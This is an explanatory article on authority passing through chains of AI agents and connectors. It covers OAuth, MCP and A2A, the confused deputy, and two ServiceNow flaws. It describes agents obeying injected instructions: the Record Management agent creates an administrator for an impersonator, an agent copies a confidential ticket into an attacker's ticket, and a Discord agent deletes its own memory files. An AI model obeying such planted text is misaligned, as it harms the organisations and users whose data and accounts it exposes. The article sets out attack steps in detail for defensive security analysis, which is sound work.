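# Cross-agent impersonation and service compromise through chained connectors in AI agent systems

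## Agents, connectors and borrowed authority

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Unlike a plain chatbot, which can only return text, an agent can read a mailbox, change a record or order a payment. It reaches an outside service through a connector, software that sends requests to the service and usually stores the credential the service requires. Agents also pass work to other agents, which have their own connectors. This creates a chain of agents and connectors in which each acts on a request from the one before.

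Every link in a chain of agents and connectors uses authority that came from somewhere else. A payment service at the end of the chain receives a valid credential from a connector it has on record, but it often has no way to determine which person or program made the first request, let alone who wrote the text that prompted the agent. An outsider who gets a request into the chain at a weak point may therefore reach data and actions that nobody granted them. Most of the mechanisms involved are older than AI agents, and a good description of the flaw dates from 1988.

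### The path of one request

Suppose Dana, an office worker, asks her calendar agent to claim back the taxi fare for Tuesday's client meeting. The calendar agent must look up the meeting and pass the claim to the company's expense agent, which pays through a payment connector. Dana signs in to the calendar agent as she would to any website, so at this point the software can identify her.

To read the calendar, the agent uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application Dana is using. It coordinates the language model, keeps the full conversation and handles her consent. For each outside tool, the host creates a client that communicates with exactly one MCP server, the program that offers the tool. By design, a server receives only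 the information it needs and cannot read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorization is optional, so an MCP server that requires no credential can still comply with the protocol. A protected server reached over the web requires an access token with every request. This token is a credential that lets its holder use a service within set limits. The server must check that the token was meant for it, and it must not accept or pass on any other. A server that runs on the user's own machine and exchanges messages directly with the host instead takes its credentials from its environment, for example from a stored setting.

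Because the MCP server may not pass along the token it receives, it needs a second credential for the calendar service behind it. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes how the service behind the server then authenticates only the server, and cannot identify the agent that made the request or the reason for it. If Dana approved the second credential, the calendar service can identify whose calendar it is opening, but not which program requested access.

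For the expense claim, the calendar agent uses Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents find one another and exchange tasks. In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) trace MCP to the AI company Anthropic in 2024 and A2A to Google in April 2025. Version 1.0 of A2A dates from March 2026, and Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, summarizes it as four objects. An agent card is a public file that describes an agent, its skills, its address and the kind of authentication it requires. A task is a unit of work, a message carries text or data about it, and an artifact is what the task produces. The calendar agent sees the expense agent's card and the state of the task, but not the expense agent's tools, memory or plan. The A2A project presents the two protocols as complementary, with A2A connecting agents to one another and MCP connecting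 each agent to its own tools.

A2A does not supply the credential that the calendar agent needs. Red Hat (2025) explains that the calling agent obtains it outside the protocol and sends it in the header of each request. The card must never contain this credential. The remote agent needs another credential if it has to log in to a third party's service on the calling agent's behalf. Dana's case is simpler because the expense agent's own payment connector stores the company's payment credential.

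| Step | Credential | Who holds it | What the receiver can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana to calendar agent | Login session | Dana's browser | Dana is the caller |
| Calendar agent to the calendar's MCP server | Access token for that server | The agent's MCP client | Dana approved access for this application |
| MCP server to calendar service | A separate token or key | The MCP server | A known connector is calling |
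| Calendar agent to expense agent | Credential obtained outside A2A | The calendar agent | The calendar agent is calling |
| Expense agent to payment connector | Token or key for the connector | The expense agent | The expense agent is calling |
| Connector to payment service | The company's payment credential | The payment connector | The company's connector is calling |

Dana's identity is certain at the first step but lost by the fourth, although nobody has stolen anything or broken a rule of either protocol. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that a typical MCP deployment is not a simple interaction between a user and an application, and the table shows this even for a taxi fare.

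### What an access token proves

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. The payment service in Dana's chain can verify with certainty which connector is calling but have no way to check whether Dana may order this payment. A service can also receive a valid permission from a party whose identity nobody has established.

Many connectors get their authority through OAuth, the standard that lets a user give one application access to an account at another without sharing a password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of the standard's next version, lists problems that arose when users shared their passwords instead. The application had to store the password, typically as readable text, and gained far more access than it needed. The user could shut out one application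 only by changing the password, which also shut out all the others.

With OAuth the application receives an access token in place of the password. The usual way to get one is the authorization-code flow, which involves the user, the application, the service and an authorization server that issues tokens for the service:

1. The application sends the user's browser to the authorization server. It includes its own identifier, the permissions it wants, a return address and a scrambled version of a secret that it has just generated.
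2. The authorization server checks who the user is and establishes whether she agrees to the request. The application never sees her password.
3. If she agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back to the application with a short-lived code. The draft recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most.
4. The application sends the code and the original secret straight to the authorization server. It also proves its own identity, if it has a credential for that.
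5. The authorization server checks that code, secret and return address belong together, and issues an access token.

The secret in steps 1 and 4 prevents a thief who intercepts the code from exchanging it for an access token. In the last step, the application may also get a refresh token, which lasts longer than an access token and lets the application get new ones while the user is away. Because a refresh token can renew access for a long time, Hardt and colleagues require authorization servers to tie each one to the application that received it.

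In MCP, the MCP server acts as the service. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses both MCP and A2A, makes the authorization server responsible for establishing who the user is and what access she granted. It makes the MCP server responsible for checking whether the token is valid there and whether the server's own policy allows the call.

A token's scope limits what its holder may do, for instance read a calendar but not change it. OAuth leaves each service to define its own scopes. A token's audience is the service for which the authorization server issued it. MCP clients must name the intended server when they request a token, so that the server can reject tokens meant for other servers. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an extension for trading one token for another, treats a request for several scopes at several services as a request for every scope at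 every service. A token with 3 scopes and 2 audiences can thus carry 6 rights, which is a good reason to keep both lists short.

Checking the expiry date, scope and audience of a genuine token confirms that an authorization server gave this permission to some application and that the permission has not expired. These checks do not show that the same application is presenting the token, because ordinary access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. Hardt and colleagues recommend, but do not require, tokens that work only together with a secret held by the rightful application. The checks also do not show whether the user wants this particular action, since she approved only a scope, once, perhaps months ago.

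A token is weak evidence even of who the user is. Hardt and colleagues write that "OAuth is an authorization protocol, not an authentication protocol", and they caution against the common shortcut of having an application exchange the token for a user's identifier and treat the result as a login. Applications that need to authenticate users should add a protocol designed for authentication, such as OpenID Connect.

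Some tokens do not represent a user. Under the client-credentials grant, an application authenticates as itself and receives a token for resources that it controls or that someone has arranged for it to access. A connector that uses this grant presents the same identity whether the request came from the finance director or a stranger.

When one party acts for another, a token can record this as impersonation or delegation, for which Jones and colleagues give the standard definitions. Suppose program A calls service C for user B. Under impersonation, A receives a token that identifies B, and C cannot tell A from B within the limits of that token. Under delegation, A keeps its own identity, and the token names both B, whose rights are being used, and A, which is using them. A delegation token can also list a series of actors.

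Impersonation in this sense is a legitimate technique that an administrator may choose and may limit to certain rights, a period or a single use. The word also covers an attack in which A obtains B's identity without B's consent, and C's log shows B's name in either case. Delegation gives C more information, so C could accept a payment order from Dana herself and refuse one that comes through the calendar agent. The chain in the table uses neither impersonation nor delegation, since the connector acts under its own name and Dana's does not appear.

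### The confused deputy

The danger of a program using its own authority for anyone who asks has been known for decades. Norm Hardy (1988) named the problem in *The Confused Deputy*, using an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on which language features people used in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system opened it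 and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds that none of them works. The compiler cannot reject every file outside the user's own directory, because users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It cannot reject every file in SYSX, because some users have legitimate access there. Banning only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to extend the ban whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff granted the licence. To notice the problem, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

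According to Hardy, the underlying problem is that the compiler "serves two masters and carries some authority from each". It should use its licence to write statistics and the user's rights to write debugging output. But its requests to the operating system did not specify which authority it was using, and either one sufficed. More generally, a confused deputy is a program with its own authority that can be led to use it on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The attacker only needs to make a request that the deputy will carry out, without stealing a password or breaking an access control.

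Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use before opening a file. This would have protected the billing records, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and files were not the only thing that needed protection. Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user without access to the billing file could still type its name, but would have no capability for it to give the compiler.

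A connector with a stored credential is in the same position as the compiler. The credential corresponds to the compiler's licence, and the incoming request corresponds to the file name. The security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to show the parallel. Its language model could call a tool that fetched a patient's history by patient number, and the tool accepted any number the model supplied. A logged-in patient asked for another patient's history and got it. Quarkslab then added a line to the system prompt that restricted the model to the logged-in patient, and the same request failed. However, a comment hidden in a web page that the patient gave the assistant to read caused it to disclose the other patient's history again.

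The repair that worked was to make the tool check the requested number against the logged-in user. After Quarkslab made this change, the hidden comment failed even under the original, weaker instructions. The demonstration used Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and a current model might well have ignored the comment. That hardly weakens the case for the repair, because the corrected tool rejects the request whatever the model does.

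### Prompt injection and the two failures

Quarkslab's web page is an example of prompt injection, which means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of documents as a single sequence of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to respect the labels, but this only makes the model likely to respect them, whereas an access check enforces a rule. In a direct attack, the person using the agent types the text. In an indirect attack, the attacker plants it in something the agent will read later, such as an email, a support ticket or a calendar invitation, and so does not need an account with the agent.

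MCP's separation of servers gives little protection here. Servers cannot see each other's data, but the host passes material from all of them to the same model, so a sentence from one server can influence what the agent requests from another.

Two failures can let an outsider act through a chain. The first is an unverified caller, where a service or connector carries out a request without establishing who made it, or relies on evidence that doesn't prove the caller's identity. In Quarkslab's first attack, the application had identified the logged-in user, but the tool never checked who that was. The remedy is to identify the caller and check its permissions where the action happens.

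In the other failure, every service correctly verifies the caller. The agent acts for a real user with valid credentials, but it follows text that someone else wrote. The caller and the instruction source, meaning whoever wrote that text, are therefore different people, and the logs show the user's name.

An attack depends on an unverified caller if it would fail once every service in the chain knew the verified caller and enforced that caller's permissions correctly. If it would still succeed, the problem is whose text the agent followed. Some attacks need both failures. Quarkslab's fix addresses only the unverified caller. A hidden comment can no longer open another patient's history, but it might still steer the assistant into doing anything the logged-in patient is allowed to do.

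### A worked example

We can measure the difference by counting permissions in Dana's chain. Suppose an outsider is only permitted to send Dana a calendar invitation. The calendar agent has 2 permissions, to read events and to change them. The expense agent also has 2, to read receipts and to file claims. The payment connector has 1, to send a payment. None of these permissions overlap. The outsider sends an invitation whose description asks for reimbursement of an invented expense.

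Assume first that each hop checks only its neighbour. The calendar agent reads the invitation and acts on the description. The expense agent accepts the task because it comes from the calendar agent, and the connector pays because the order comes from the expense agent. Write O, C, E and P for the permissions of the outsider, the calendar agent, the expense agent and the payment connector. The outsider's possible reach is the union of the four sets:

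O ∪ C ∪ E ∪ P, with 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6 permissions.

Six is an upper bound. The calendar agent's model may not follow the description, the expense agent may accept only certain kinds of tasks, and in a real company the sets would probably overlap, so their union would be smaller than their sum. Six is still the prudent number to plan for, because an outsider whose first invitation fails can easily send another.

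Now let the identity of the original caller travel with the request, and let every hop check whether that caller holds the permission in question. If the chain records the outsider as the caller, the reach shrinks to the intersection of the union with the outsider's own permissions:

(O ∪ C ∪ E ∪ P) ∩ O = O, which is 1 permission.

The outsider can send invitations, as before, and gains nothing from the agents.

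That result depends on whose name the chain records. Dana, not the outsider, is logged in to the calendar agent. When she asks it on Monday morning for a summary of her week, it reads the invitation and sends the request to the expense agent under her name. Let D be the set of Dana's permissions, and assume it covers all five things that the two agents and the connector can do. Each hop now checks Dana's permissions, finds the one it needs, and proceeds. The set (C ∪ E ∪ P) ∩ D has 5 members, and adding the permission to send invitations brings the outsider's total back to 6.

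If the company does not allow Dana to order payments, the figure drops to 5. Checking the caller therefore still limits the harm to what the victim could have done, which helps much more when the victim is a junior employee than when the victim is an administrator. The check cannot hold the outsider to their own permissions, because the outsider's name appears nowhere in the chain.

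## ServiceNow, 2025: an email address accepted as proof of identity

ServiceNow sells an online platform on which large organizations run internal services such as IT support, equipment orders and staff requests. Each customer has its own installation, with its own data and user accounts. In October 2025 Aaron Costello reported that someone without an account could act as any user of an installation by supplying that user's email address. Costello is chief of security research at AppOmni, which sells security products for online business software. He called the flaw BodySnatcher, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-12420.

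BodySnatcher is the clearest example of an unverified caller. The attacker did not need a stolen password or a prompt injection. Before running an AI agent, the platform checked the permissions of the user whose email address the attacker had supplied.

### How an outside chat reaches ServiceNow

Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's chatbot, is older than the company's AI agents and much more limited. It works out what a user wants from a typed message and starts a matching "topic", a workflow with fixed paths that a developer wrote for one task, such as resetting a password or filing a support ticket.

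Many companies want their staff to use these topics from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. The Virtual Agent API, an interface for other programs, makes this possible. All outside integrations send their messages to the same web address and include an identifier for their channel. ServiceNow uses the identifier to find the integration's provider record. The settings in this record determine how ServiceNow authenticates the integration, translates its messages and identifies the user who sent them.

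The provider record can use a method called message authentication, instead of OAuth, to authenticate an integration. In its simplest form, the integration sends a fixed secret with every request, like a password. ServiceNow's *Configure Message Authentication for inbound communication* also describes a variant in which the integration uses the secret to compute a signature for each message. Both variants identify a program rather than a person, since a company's Slack integration has one secret even if thousands of employees write through it.

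Automatic account linking is meant to identify the employee. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, explained the procedure in a guide last updated on 27 October 2025, four days after Costello's report. ServiceNow first authenticates the provider. If that succeeds, it takes an email address from the request and looks for a user profile with the same address. It can match only on the email address. Once it finds a profile, the conversation continues with that user's rights. With OAuth account linking, by contrast, the user approves the link at the service that holds the account.

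ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations*, from March 2026, describes the same matching for Slack and Teams and treats it as a form of login. When the two addresses agree, the user is "automatically linked (authenticated)". This can be reasonable, because an employee has already logged in to Slack and the integration passes on the address Slack has on file for her. The address alone doesn't prove who she is, since colleagues, clients and anyone with her business card also know it. All the assurance comes from the integration's secret, which shows that the message came from a program that had grounds for naming this user, so outsiders who learn the secret can name any user.

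### Two weaknesses in the new providers

ServiceNow introduced the flawed providers in version 5.0.24 of Now Assist AI Agents, the application that adds AI agents to its platform. They authenticated messages with a fixed secret that was the same in every customer's installation. Anyone who learned it could send messages to any other customer where these providers were active. Costello told the news site TechInformed that this was the attacker's initial entry point. The secret alone gave an attacker little access, because Virtual Agent still treated the sender as an unauthenticated outsider.

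The new providers also used the most basic account linking, which required only an email address. A sender who had the secret and supplied an existing user's address could act as that user for the rest of the conversation.

Many ServiceNow customers protect their accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, or with single sign-on, which sends every user to the company's central login page. Neither would have stopped this attack, however strict the customer's login policy, because both protect the login and automatic linking took the place of a login.

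ServiceNow did have stricter linking for its text-message channel, where administrators can require a PIN and a one-time code before it links a user. Anyone who fails the check can continue only as a guest. AppOmni notes that customers can require a second factor for any provider, but they must both change the setting and ensure that the script that performs the link carries out the check. If the new providers had required a second factor by default, the attack would have failed at the impersonation stage.

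The two weaknesses were much worse together than either would have been alone. An attacker would have had to steal the target company's own secret if each customer had a different one. Even with the shared secret, strangers could only have chatted with a bot anonymously if proving identity had required a second factor.

### From a phishing risk to administrator access

AppOmni describes the risk from the two weaknesses together as relatively minimal on its own. At first, the best use Costello found for them was phishing. If the customer offered live support, an undocumented option let the attacker send support staff a message that appeared to come from the administrator's account, perhaps asking for a login for a new contractor. The attacker could not see any replies, however, because these providers sent them all to an address fixed in their settings.

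The risk was greater because ServiceNow had built these providers to support A2A, so that other companies' agents could hand tasks to its own. The platform had a separate A2A interface for this, which required callers to have a ServiceNow account, and Costello found no way around that requirement. But after login, the interface only rewrote each request into the Virtual Agent API's format and placed it in Virtual Agent's queue. The same message could enter that queue through the Virtual Agent API, which required only the shared secret.

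To find out what those contents were, Costello used administrator access to an installation to read the values that the A2A code used. He traced them to an internal topic whose only purpose was to run AI agents. Customers could not open this topic in ServiceNow's design tool. As far as he could reconstruct it, the topic takes an agent's identifier and an objective in ordinary language. It records who the calling user is, has a planner divide the objective into subtasks, puts these in order and runs the agent on them.

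An AI agent could run outside testing as long as it was active and the calling user had the necessary permissions. People who worked with the platform had generally believed that someone first had to deploy the agent to a channel with Now Assist switched on. As in Dana's chain, the permission check relied on the name on record, so an attacker who supplied an administrator's email address passed it with an administrator's permissions.

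The attacker's options then depended on which agents were available. ServiceNow shipped several example agents to every customer who installed the application, and one of them, the Record Management agent, had a tool that could create a record in any table of the database. The platform stores user accounts in one table and role assignments in another, so this agent could create an administrator. The identifiers of the agent and the administrator role did not vary between installations, so the attacker needed to know only one suitable email address for a particular customer.

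For the demonstration, Costello impersonated an administrator and asked the agent to create a new user and give that user the administrator role. The one-way channel could have prevented this, because assigning the role requires the new account's identifier, which the platform generates when it creates the account and the attacker never sees. Costello got around this by putting both steps into one request. The agent created the account, obtained its identifier and used it to assign the role.

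The agent was also in supervised mode, which required it to ask for confirmation before acting. Costello could not see the question but could predict it, so he waited a few seconds and sent a message telling the agent to proceed. He did the same before the role assignment. Then he reset the new account's password through the ordinary forgotten-password page and logged in as an administrator.

Supervised mode is a sensible protection against an agent that misunderstands its user, but it gave no protection here because the attacker controlled the conversation used for both the request and the confirmation. Asking the real administrator through another channel, such as a prompt on her phone, would probably have exposed the attempt.

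Costello argues that a customer that permitted logins only through single sign-on would still have been vulnerable. The attacker could have told the agent to turn on direct login first, or to create an open interface to the database, which would have made a login unnecessary.

### The repair, and what is known about exploitation

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow acknowledged the report the same day. On 30 October, ServiceNow deployed a security update to what it called the majority of the installations it hosts (The Hacker News, 2026). It also gave the update to partners and to customers who run the software themselves, and it wrote to customers about the flaw. The public learned of the flaw much later. According to the news site The Stack, ServiceNow kept its short advisory on a portal that only customers could open.

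The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), shows that ServiceNow reserved the number on 28 October 2025 but did not publish the entry until 12 January 2026. ServiceNow told Costello that the delay gave customers who run the software themselves time to install the update. The entry appeared two days before he planned to publish his own account.

| Product | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
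|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | From 5.0.24 up to 5.1.17; in the 5.2 series, everything before 5.2.19 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | Everything up to 3.15.1; in the 4.0 series, everything before 4.0.4 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

The version numbers in the table come from AppOmni. MITRE's record, for which ServiceNow supplied the details, lists a slightly later first affected version of Now Assist AI Agents, 5.0.26. AppOmni told customers on ServiceNow's own cloud that they did not need to do anything, while ServiceNow mentioned separate updates for hosted customers with "unique configurations" and advised anyone who had not yet updated to do so.

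ServiceNow's immediate response was to replace the shared secret and remove the Record Management agent. This stopped the attack Costello had demonstrated, but neither change makes an email address better evidence of who is writing. The new secret works only until someone obtains it. Removing the agent limits what an impostor could do, but customers can build equally powerful agents, and some will have good reasons to.

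AppOmni therefore recommends requiring a second factor for account linking, reviewing agents before deployment, and switching off unused agents. ServiceNow's management tool flags agents that have been idle for more than 90 days. Only the second factor addresses the cause, but the other measures are worthwhile because an active agent was exposed here even if its owner had never connected it to any channel. None of these measures would have been obvious to a customer before October 2025, because the faulty providers and the agent both came from the vendor. Costello told The Stack that customers can do little in such cases and rely on the vendor for the repair.

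Nobody has reported an attack that used BodySnatcher. ServiceNow said it was "unaware of this issue being exploited in the wild" (Willing, 2026, *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow's API and Agents*). A note that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added to the official record on 14 January 2026 also lists no exploitation. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2025-12420* gives a score of 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how likely attackers are to exploit the flaw, but this is a forecast and not evidence about what happened before the repair.

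This is moderately reassuring at best, because an attack would have been hard to notice. Costello told TechInformed that the conversation logs do not show whether someone spoofed the user who started a conversation. An investigator reading them would see what looked like an administrator making a routine request for an agent to create an account. Better clues would have been an unfamiliar network address in the transaction logs or a new account with an email address outside the company. A customer that never compared these records could have missed an intrusion.

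By contrast, *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) reported that someone had apparently abused a different flaw on the same platform, a faulty programming interface, to reach customer data.

### An AI vulnerability or an ordinary one

AppOmni calls BodySnatcher "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date". It cites the flaw's reach: nearly half of its customers among the hundred largest US companies use the affected applications. AppOmni has a commercial interest in this description, since the same article promotes AgentGuard, its product for protecting ServiceNow agents. The figure also covers only AppOmni's own customers. But ServiceNow itself accepted that an unauthenticated person could impersonate a user and do whatever that user was entitled to do.

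Severity scores do not settle the question. ServiceNow rated BodySnatcher 9.3 out of 10 on the current version of the standard scale, and Shodan lists it at 9.8 on the previous version. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes checking agents' permissions outside the machine on which they run, mentions a 2025 flaw in widely used MCP software with a score of 9.6, between BodySnatcher's two scores. At the end of August, Arghire (2026), in *ServiceNow Patches 3 Critical Code Injection Vulnerabilities*, reported three flaws of maximum severity on the same platform, two of which let attackers run their own code. These do not refute AppOmni's claim, which dates from January 2026 and concerns AI-driven flaws known then, but BodySnatcher is no longer the highest-scoring flaw on ServiceNow's platform.

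Snyk, another security vendor, takes the opposing view. Its *ServiceNow's Virtual Agent Vulnerability Shows Why AI Security Needs Traditional AppSec Foundations* (2026) attributes the incident to a secret written into the product, an identity check that accepted an email address, and an agent with too many privileges. Snyk considers these classic application security faults, not a problem with the AI model. It argues that automated code analysis could have found the secret and that a design review could have caught the account linking. Snyk sells tools for both, so its reading of the case, like the other vendor's, suits its own products.

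Snyk's explanation of the cause is still better supported, since the same kind of mistake occurs in software without agents. *AuraForge* (2026), a study of how to train coding agents to write secure software, describes a 2025 flaw in Sentry. When a single sign-on login arrived with the email address of an existing account, Sentry asked for confirmation before linking the two. The code then checked that the account existed, which it always did, but not that the person confirming owned it. An attacker who could get a login provider to attest that the victim's address was theirs could click "confirm" and log in as the victim from then on. The mistake is easy to repeat, as four attempted solutions that the study examined checked that somebody was logged in but did not compare that person with the account's owner.

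AppOmni's analysis shows how much the agents contributed. Costello could send one-way phishing messages using only the shared secret and email-only linking. A route to the agents let him become an administrator, although the identity check was equally bad in both cases. AppOmni writes that "AI agents significantly amplify the impact of traditional security flaws", which is almost exactly Snyk's position, so the two companies disagree mainly about the label.

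"Amplify" understates one part of the agent's role. A fixed topic with the same database rights would also have been dangerous, but it could have created an administrator only if a developer had written those steps into it. The agent took an objective in plain language, worked out the steps and carried the new account's identifier from one to the next. An attacker who could not see any replies could therefore still complete a task that depended on them.

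It is harder to say how common such cases are. *aiAuthZ* examines 11 documented failures of AI agents and classes seven as fundamentally failures of identity or authorization. Its definition covers any case in which an agent trusted a message, a document or another agent and did something that no authorized person had requested. That puts BodySnatcher in the same group as prompt injection, including the agent discovery attack that Costello had earlier demonstrated on the same platform. A stricter check on callers would have stopped BodySnatcher but does not stop prompt injection.

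In some cases the language model itself checks identity. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a test on Discord in which an attacker took the display name of an agent's owner. In a channel where the agent had already dealt with the attacker, the agent compared user IDs and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, the agent relied on the display name and the tone of the messages, and it followed the attacker's instructions to delete the files that held its memory and tool settings. A more careful model might have asked for better proof. At ServiceNow, ordinary code had decided who the caller was before any agent started, and the platform then stored the impersonated user's name in the agent's short-term memory as the name of the person it was serving.

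## ServiceNow Now Assist: a weak agent recruits a stronger one

BodySnatcher let an outsider pose as an administrator. In November 2025, two months before that flaw became public, Costello described an attack on the same platform that relied on a real administrator. A user with few rights wrote a support ticket. When an administrator logged in and asked an AI agent about it, the ticket's text led the administrator's agents to copy a confidential record to a place where that user could read it. The platform correctly identified the administrator as the caller at every step, even though the instruction came from the user who wrote the ticket.

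AppOmni calls the technique second-order prompt injection. It is a form of indirect prompt injection in which the agent that reads the injected instructions does not need to be able to carry them out, because it can get help from another agent that can.

### How Now Assist agents find one another

Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI features, lets an agent hand over part of a task to another agent even if no developer has placed the two in a common workflow. Three settings must permit this "agent discovery", and AppOmni found that all three did so by default:

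- The underlying language model must support discovery. Customers could choose between ServiceNow's own model and one from OpenAI on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and both supported it.
- The agents must belong to the same team. ServiceNow automatically grouped all agents that a customer deployed to the same channel, such as the standard Virtual Agent chat, often without the customer noticing.
- The agent must carry the mark "discoverable". It received this mark when the customer published it.

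An administrator could remove the mark, but might not have seen a reason to. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer*, from May 2025, explains that a discoverable agent starts when it matches something a user has typed, but does not mention requests from other agents.

Now Assist coordinates its agents through two components that most administrators never see. The AiA ReAct Engine passes information between agents and assigns them tasks. When the engine needs an agent for a task, the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable one, but only among discoverable agents in the team that belongs to the channel where the conversation began. According to ServiceNow's *Understand AI agents* (2026), a central benefit of the product is that agents can turn to the Orchestrator for help when they run into difficulties.

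### The ticket test

Costello deployed several agents to a chat channel that only the administrator could use. The attack involved two of them, both supplied by ServiceNow. The first, which categorizes incidents, reads and summarizes support tickets. The second, the Record Management agent, also had a part in BodySnatcher. AppOmni describes it here as able to read, create and update records in any table derived from the platform's general task table, including the one for support tickets. Costello then created a user who could write tickets but could not open anyone else's.

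The attack went as follows:

1. The low-privileged user created a ticket and put an instruction to AI agents in its description. The instruction told any agent reading the ticket to copy the description of a different ticket into this one before doing anything else, and to look for other agents if it could not do so itself.
2. The administrator asked the categorizing agent to deal with the new ticket. The agent read the description and treated the instruction as part of its task.
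3. The categorizing agent could not update records. The platform looked for an agent that could, and found the Record Management agent in the same team.
4. The Record Management agent opened the other ticket, which the low-privileged user had no right to see, and wrote its contents into the user's ticket.
5. The user opened their own ticket and read the contents.

The two tickets had consecutive numbers, so an attacker would not have needed inside knowledge to name a target. The copied text went into the same field as the instruction, so it presumably replaced it. An administrator who later looked at the ticket would have found a strange description but perhaps no sign of what had put it there.

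With more complex instructions, Costello got an agent to give the attacker's account the administrator role. If the installation could send email, he could also have agents send the contents of records to an outside address. AppOmni does not report the number of attempts for any of these tests, so they show that the attack is possible but not how reliably it works.

### Why the access rules did not stop it

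ServiceNow's access rules worked correctly throughout. They would have blocked the low-privileged user if that user had requested the confidential ticket directly. When the Record Management agent requested it, the platform checked the rights of the administrator, who was allowed to read it.

ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* (2026) describes the two identities under which an agent can run. By default, it runs as a "dynamic user", with the identity and roles of whoever started it. A customer can instead give it an "AI user", an identity of its own with fixed roles. The agent's access list determines only who may start it, not what it may do afterwards. ServiceNow warns that customers often miss this distinction.

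Running an agent as the person who started it is usually the safer choice. The Tymshare compiler was dangerous because it had a licence of its own, which any user could use. An agent without its own licence cannot give a junior employee more power than the employee already has. But this protects against the person who starts the agent, and in Costello's test that person was the victim. His setup was also an ordinary one for a help desk, where people with many rights read tickets written by people with few.

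A fixed identity with narrow roles would have limited the harm better in this case, because a request from an administrator would not have given the agent more access. But a fixed identity can also easily make matters worse. ServiceNow's example of when to use an AI user is an agent that needs higher privileges than the people who start it, which puts the agent in the same position as the compiler.

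The platform's protection against prompt injection, a language model that is part of Now Assist Guardian, was on during the tests. ServiceNow trained the model on known techniques, such as role playing and requests to ignore other instructions. The company cautions that it may miss some attempts (*Now Assist Guardian*, 2026). Costello's instruction was to do something else before the agent's task, rather than to abandon the task, and this may have made the injection harder to recognize.

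Guardian may have missed the instruction, or it may have detected it and only logged it. According to the July 2025 version of ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection*, the feature logged suspected attacks, and customers could choose whether it should also block them. AppOmni does not mention which setting Costello used or whether the log showed anything. In the March 2026 version, blocking is the default for most Now Assist features, though customers must configure it themselves for those they have built. That change would help only if Guardian had recognized the instruction.

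### Intended behaviour

ServiceNow told Costello that the platform was working as intended, and it revised its documentation to explain the settings better. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the settings were deliberate. Costello did not dispute this, and told The Hacker News that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior".

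The company's position is defensible for each design choice separately. Agents are meant to help one another and to act for the person who started them, and customers can change every setting involved. The position is less convincing for the combination, because a customer who published two useful agents to the same chat gave one a working route to the other without choosing to, and the dangerous agent came with the product. Customers can hardly weigh the risk if they don't know these settings exist.

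ServiceNow did tighten the controls soon afterwards. In December 2025 it introduced role masking, which Chen describes as a required setting for agents that run as a dynamic user. Chen does not connect it with AppOmni's finding. The builder of an agent lists the roles the agent may use, and the agent then receives only those roles that are both on the list and held by the person who started it. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026) explains that a workflow can have a list too, and that the restrictions accumulate. If R is the set of the user's roles, W the workflow's list and A the agent's list, the agent runs with

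R ∩ W ∩ A.

Suppose an administrator has the roles *admin* and *itil*, and both lists contain only *itil*, which ServiceNow gives as an example of a role that lets an agent reach incident records. The agent then runs with only *itil*, so an instruction hidden in a ticket could no longer make it hand out the administrator role. It could probably still copy one ticket into another, as in the leak that Costello demonstrated, because both are incident records that it needs for its ordinary work. Administrators with sufficient rights can also switch off the role masking requirement for a particular agent, though ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an agentic workflow* advises against this.

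Newly activated installations now also prevent any agent without an access list from starting. This is good practice, but it would not have affected the test, because the administrator was allowed to start both agents.

### Supervised actions and separate teams

AppOmni's first recommendation is to use supervised mode for tools that change records or send email. Unlike in BodySnatcher, the approval request would go to the real administrator. If the administrator had asked for a summary of one ticket, they would be asked to approve a change to it using text from another ticket, and would refuse if they read the request carefully.

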